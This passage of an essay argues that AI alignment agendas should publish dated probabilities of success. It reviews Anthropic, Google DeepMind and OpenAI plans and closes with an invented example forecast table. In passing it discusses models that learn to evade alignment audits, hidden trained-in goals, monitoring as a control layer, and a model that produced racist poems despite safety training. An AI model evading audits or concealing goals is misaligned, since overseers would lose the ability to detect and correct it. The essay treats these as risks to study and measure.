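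Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, by alignment researcher Sam Bowman, comes closest to a success curve of anything in the table. Bowman proposes that developers train a model, audit it in many different ways, and return to an earlier stage of training whenever they find signs of misalignment. He claims that, on short timelines, this process is fairly likely to reach a point where the audits find no more warning signs, and that if it does, the model is very likely to be aligned.

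Multiplying the two gives a chance of success of 44% if "fairly likely" means 55% and "very likely" means 80%, or 76% if they mean 80% and 95%. Bowman also thinks that a definitive solution to alignment "could easily take many years" and probably won't come in time. He has therefore described a quick agenda with decent odds and a slow one with poor near-term odds, leaving out only the numbers and a second time period. He limits his claims to early AGI, and expects both to weaken for systems that reason much better than people.

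Google DeepMind's plan is the longest of the five, at about 80,000 words, and its researchers call it a roadmap rather than a solution. They would try to train models that don't pursue bad goals, and use monitoring and restricted access to prevent harm if that fails. One critic listed eight conditions that the plan depends on. If all eight were necessary and each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. At 80% each, it would have a 17% chance. A second line of defence can raise the odds. If training has a 60% chance of being enough and monitoring would prevent harm in half of the remaining cases, the chance of avoiding harm is 80%. Google DeepMind has published the structure needed for this kind of calculation, but not the probabilities.

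Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals, not commitments. Anthropic has high confidence that it can achieve most parts of one alignment goal and moderate confidence in the parts that need interpretability, because examining a new model's internals may take longer than releasing the model.

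The roadmap expresses "moderate" confidence that Anthropic will carry out certain checks, and a company could complete every check on a misaligned model. But the roadmap attaches a degree of confidence to a stated goal, and Anthropic added a dated progress update in October 2026. Replacing "moderate" with probabilities for two different dates would be a small change.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reviewed the strategies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It found that none had presented an alignment or control strategy with a quantitative estimate of its chance of success. It found no official strategy documents for DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

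This test was easier than asking for a success curve, because a single estimate would have passed. All seven companies failed it, so none had published a success curve either as of 2025. The seven include most of the best-known developers, so this is good evidence about the top of the industry, but much weaker evidence about small research groups, whose agendas are narrower and whose chances of success are easier to estimate.

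### Reasons people have given

Leike has explained why he doesn't like giving such numbers. In 2023 the podcaster Rob Wiblin asked him for the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. Leike replied that his answer would depend more on his mood than on the world, and that an accurate one would have to combine many scenarios. He thought it more useful to ask how much people could improve things, but he then accepted Wiblin's range of more than 10% and less than 90%.

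He was talking about catastrophe, but a researcher could say the same about an agenda. If the estimate changes with the researcher's mood, the researcher can make it on several days and publish the spread. The objection about scenarios supports using a success curve, because fixing the number of years and the effort path removes many of the scenarios that a headline estimate has to combine. The curve also helps with the question Leike preferred. If F(4) is 18% and F(10) is 45%, six more years of research would improve the odds by 27 percentage points.

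Leike could have used that number himself. He told Wiblin that if AI became very powerful before the team had a solution, he would show the evidence and argue that everyone should slow down. A government would first ask him how much longer he needed.

Bowman's reason is more technical. Developers who retrain a model until it passes their audits risk selecting one that is good at evading audits. How dangerous this is depends partly on how likely misalignment was in the first place, which he says makes quantitative estimates quite uncertain. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. Passing would then lower a 10% chance of misalignment to about 1%, but a 90% chance only to about 47%.

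A single published number would hide that difference, but Bowman could publish the result for several starting assumptions and let readers choose the one they believe. Insisting on a figure as exact as 37.4% would be false precision. A range such as "between 20% and 50%, depending mostly on how common misalignment is" is imprecise but still much more informative than "fairly likely".

Secrecy is another possible reason. Before the Superalignment team existed, Rob Bensinger of MIRI publicly challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans, as OpenAI had done. He accepted that they might keep some steps vague, because a plan could reveal how to build more capable AI, or put people off a good but strange idea by explaining it too briefly. These are a critic's reasons, offered on the companies' behalf. They apply much less to a probability than to a plan, because a competitor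 who reads that F(5) is 20% learns very little about how to train a model.

### Reasons inferred from incentives

Other explanations come from looking at what an organisation would lose by publishing, since the organisations themselves haven't offered them.

The best-supported explanation for why success curves are rare is that there is no agreed definition of success. OpenAI's criterion required convincing a community of experts, and Leike told Filan that those experts disagree about how hard the problem is and which directions are most promising. He worried less about systems being misaligned than about people not knowing how aligned their systems were. Google DeepMind's researchers list numerical measures for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) among the problems they haven't solved. A company can avoid the disagreement by choosing a narrower goal, such as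 finding planted goals in a particular kind of model, though achieving it may not reassure anybody about superintelligence.

Companies may also worry about revealing when they expect dangerous AI. People do infer such dates from research goals. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI had picked four years because Leike expected AGI to arrive then, and Leike answered that four years was a middle ground between ambitious and achievable. But these dates can't be much of a secret, because companies have stated them publicly. OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive this decade, Google DeepMind considers AGI plausible before 2030, and an executive at Zhipu AI predicted in 2024 that AGI would reach ordinary human level within 5 to 10 years.

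A success curve could embarrass a company when combined with its forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. If a company expects dangerous AI in two years and publishes a 5% chance of success by then (F(2) = 5%), it has told the public that it probably won't be able to align what it is building. Publishing the curve and the forecast separately doesn't help, because any journalist can put them together. This seems to me the most plausible commercial reason for not publishing a curve, though it is also a reason for the public to want the numbers. If the company won't estimate the curve, an outside panel could, as happened with the energy programmes.

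Third-person evidence for effects on funding, hiring and lawsuits is thin.

OpenAI used its announcement partly to recruit, telling machine learning experts that the problem was tractable and that they could make "enormous contributions". Stating a 15% chance of success would have changed that pitch, though some people might have found it more persuasive. Lawyers could object to a low number because it shows that the company knew about a danger, and to a high one because it looks like a promise. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so its lawyers could probably have accepted a modest estimate for one research programme.

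Disagreement among staff is easier to document. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he and Dario Amodei already disagreed at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects something to change when models become smarter than the people supervising them, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point.

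Irving saw a small version of the problem at DeepMind, where his team trained a model to answer factual questions without being racist and then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving thinks the companies' current plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

An organisation with this kind of split can publish everyone's estimates anonymously instead of negotiating a single official one. It should also report who has left. Irving suspects that people who trust models to generalise well are more likely to stay at the companies. Suppose five researchers give an agenda a 20% chance and five give it 60%, for an average of 40%. If three of the pessimists resign, the average rises to about 49%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the research.

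Finally, an organisation may fear that people will quote a low number without its condition. Something similar happened to Leike, who asked on Twitter in March 2023 whether it was wise to rush language models into the whole economy and later told Wiblin that people had read the tweet in lots of different ways. Publishing two points together, such as "5% in two years and 55% in twenty", makes misquotation harder but won't stop someone who wants to quote only the 5%. Publishing no number carries a similar risk, because critics and supporters then supply their own.

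### Scoring a curve when history happens once

Even an organisation with nothing to lose might doubt that a success curve is worth publishing, because nobody can check most of it. The deadline arrives only once, after a particular number of years and amount of effort. If dangerous AI arrives in year six, nobody finds out what the researchers would have achieved by year twenty, so a forecaster can give almost any value for F(20) without being proved wrong.

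Even the part of a forecast that people can check provides little evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives an agenda a 20% chance of success within five years and another gives it 5%. If you trusted them equally at first and five years pass without success, you should then give the second forecaster about a 54% chance of being the better guide, up from 50%.

Dated milestones let readers check a forecast earlier and more often. Leike's plan had one due in mid-2025 and another in mid-2026. If he had given a probability for each, readers could have started scoring his forecasts two years before the final date. Forecasters could also link their long-range estimates to such milestones by stating in advance how F(10) would change if each one were met or missed.

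Pooling forecasts across agendas helps even more. Suppose the same two forecasters give each of 40 agendas a 20% and a 5% chance, respectively, of succeeding within five years. The first expects eight successes and the second expects two. If two agendas succeed, and the outcomes are independent, that result is about 43 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's. The field has around 70 agendas by one count, so 40 isn't unrealistic, though many would first need a success criterion.

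But the agendas aren't independent. If 30 of the 40 depend on today's training methods staying in use, one new method could make all 30 fail, and the forecaster would seem to have made 30 mistakes instead of one. Leaders who volunteer for such an exercise may also be the ones who expect to do well, and organisations can close teams or cut budgets before the results are due, as OpenAI did.

Irving's argument shows that skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to predicting whether an agenda succeeds. An agenda might pass every test on models less capable than people and fail on the first model that is more capable. A forecaster with an excellent record on such tests would have shown skill only at predicting the tests. Likewise, if two forecasters both correctly say that 5% of agendas succeed within two years, but one gives them a 30% chance within twenty years and the other gives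 70%, their two-year record can't show whose twenty-year forecast is more accurate.

So most forecasts at the long end of the curve will stay unscored. Governments still have to decide whether a ten-year delay is justified, and they will rely on somebody's guess about what ten years of research would achieve. If that guess is written down, people can at least examine the reasons for it and notice when it changes. F(2) and F(5) deserve more weight once a forecaster has a track record, but F(20) is best treated as an argued opinion.

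### A statement on one page

Below is an example of a complete statement for an invented agenda that develops tools for finding hidden goals in AI models. All years are counted from 1 September 2026, when the team published the first version, so that readers can compare later versions directly.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Version 4, 1 December 2026 |
| Success criterion | Auditors using the tools find at least 18 of 20 goals that a separate team has trained into copies of a frontier model, with at most 2 false alarms on 20 clean copies. An outside group repeats the result. The first pass counts permanently, and the team reports later failures on new designs separately. |
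| Effort path | 40 full-time researchers, rising to 80 by 2031; $25 million a year, rising to $50 million; full access to one frontier model. AI progress continues, and AI agents run most routine experiments from 2028. |
| F(2) | 6% |
| F(5) | 22% |
| F(10) | 40% (the middle half of 15 estimators gave 25–55%) |
| F(20) | 52% |
| Ceiling | 60% |
| Deadline forecast, published separately | 25% at 2 years, 30% at 5, 20% at 10, 15% at 20, 10% never |
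| Stand-in for the deadline | The first AI system that can do all of a leading company's AI research without people |
| Headline estimate | 30%, assuming that the deadline doesn't depend on how hard the research is |
| Milestone for September 2027 | The tools find 15 of 20 planted goals in a small open model: 60% chance. F(10) becomes 54% after a hit and 19% after a miss. |
| Milestone for September 2029 | The tools find 15 of 20 in a frontier model whose trainers tried to hide them: 30% chance. F(10) becomes 75% after a hit and 25% after a miss. |

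The log keeps every earlier curve and deadline forecast. The curves list F(2), F(5), F(10), F(20) and the ceiling, and the forecasts list the same four deadlines followed by "never".

| Version | Success curve (%) | Deadline forecast (%) | Headline | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 4, 18, 40, 55, 65 | 10, 25, 30, 25, 10 | 37% | First version |
| 1 October | 4, 18, 40, 55, 65 | 20, 30, 25, 15, 10 | 31% | Deadline news: a new model does far more AI research unaided than the team expected |
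| 1 November | 8, 26, 46, 58, 66 | 20, 30, 25, 15, 10 | 36% | Agenda news: the tools find 11 of 20 planted goals in a first trial, when the team expected 6 |
| 1 December | 6, 22, 40, 52, 60 | 25, 30, 20, 15, 10 | 30% | Both: a new training method makes models more capable and harder to read. Averaged over the two orders, the deadline accounts for 1.8 points of the fall and the agenda for 4.5. |
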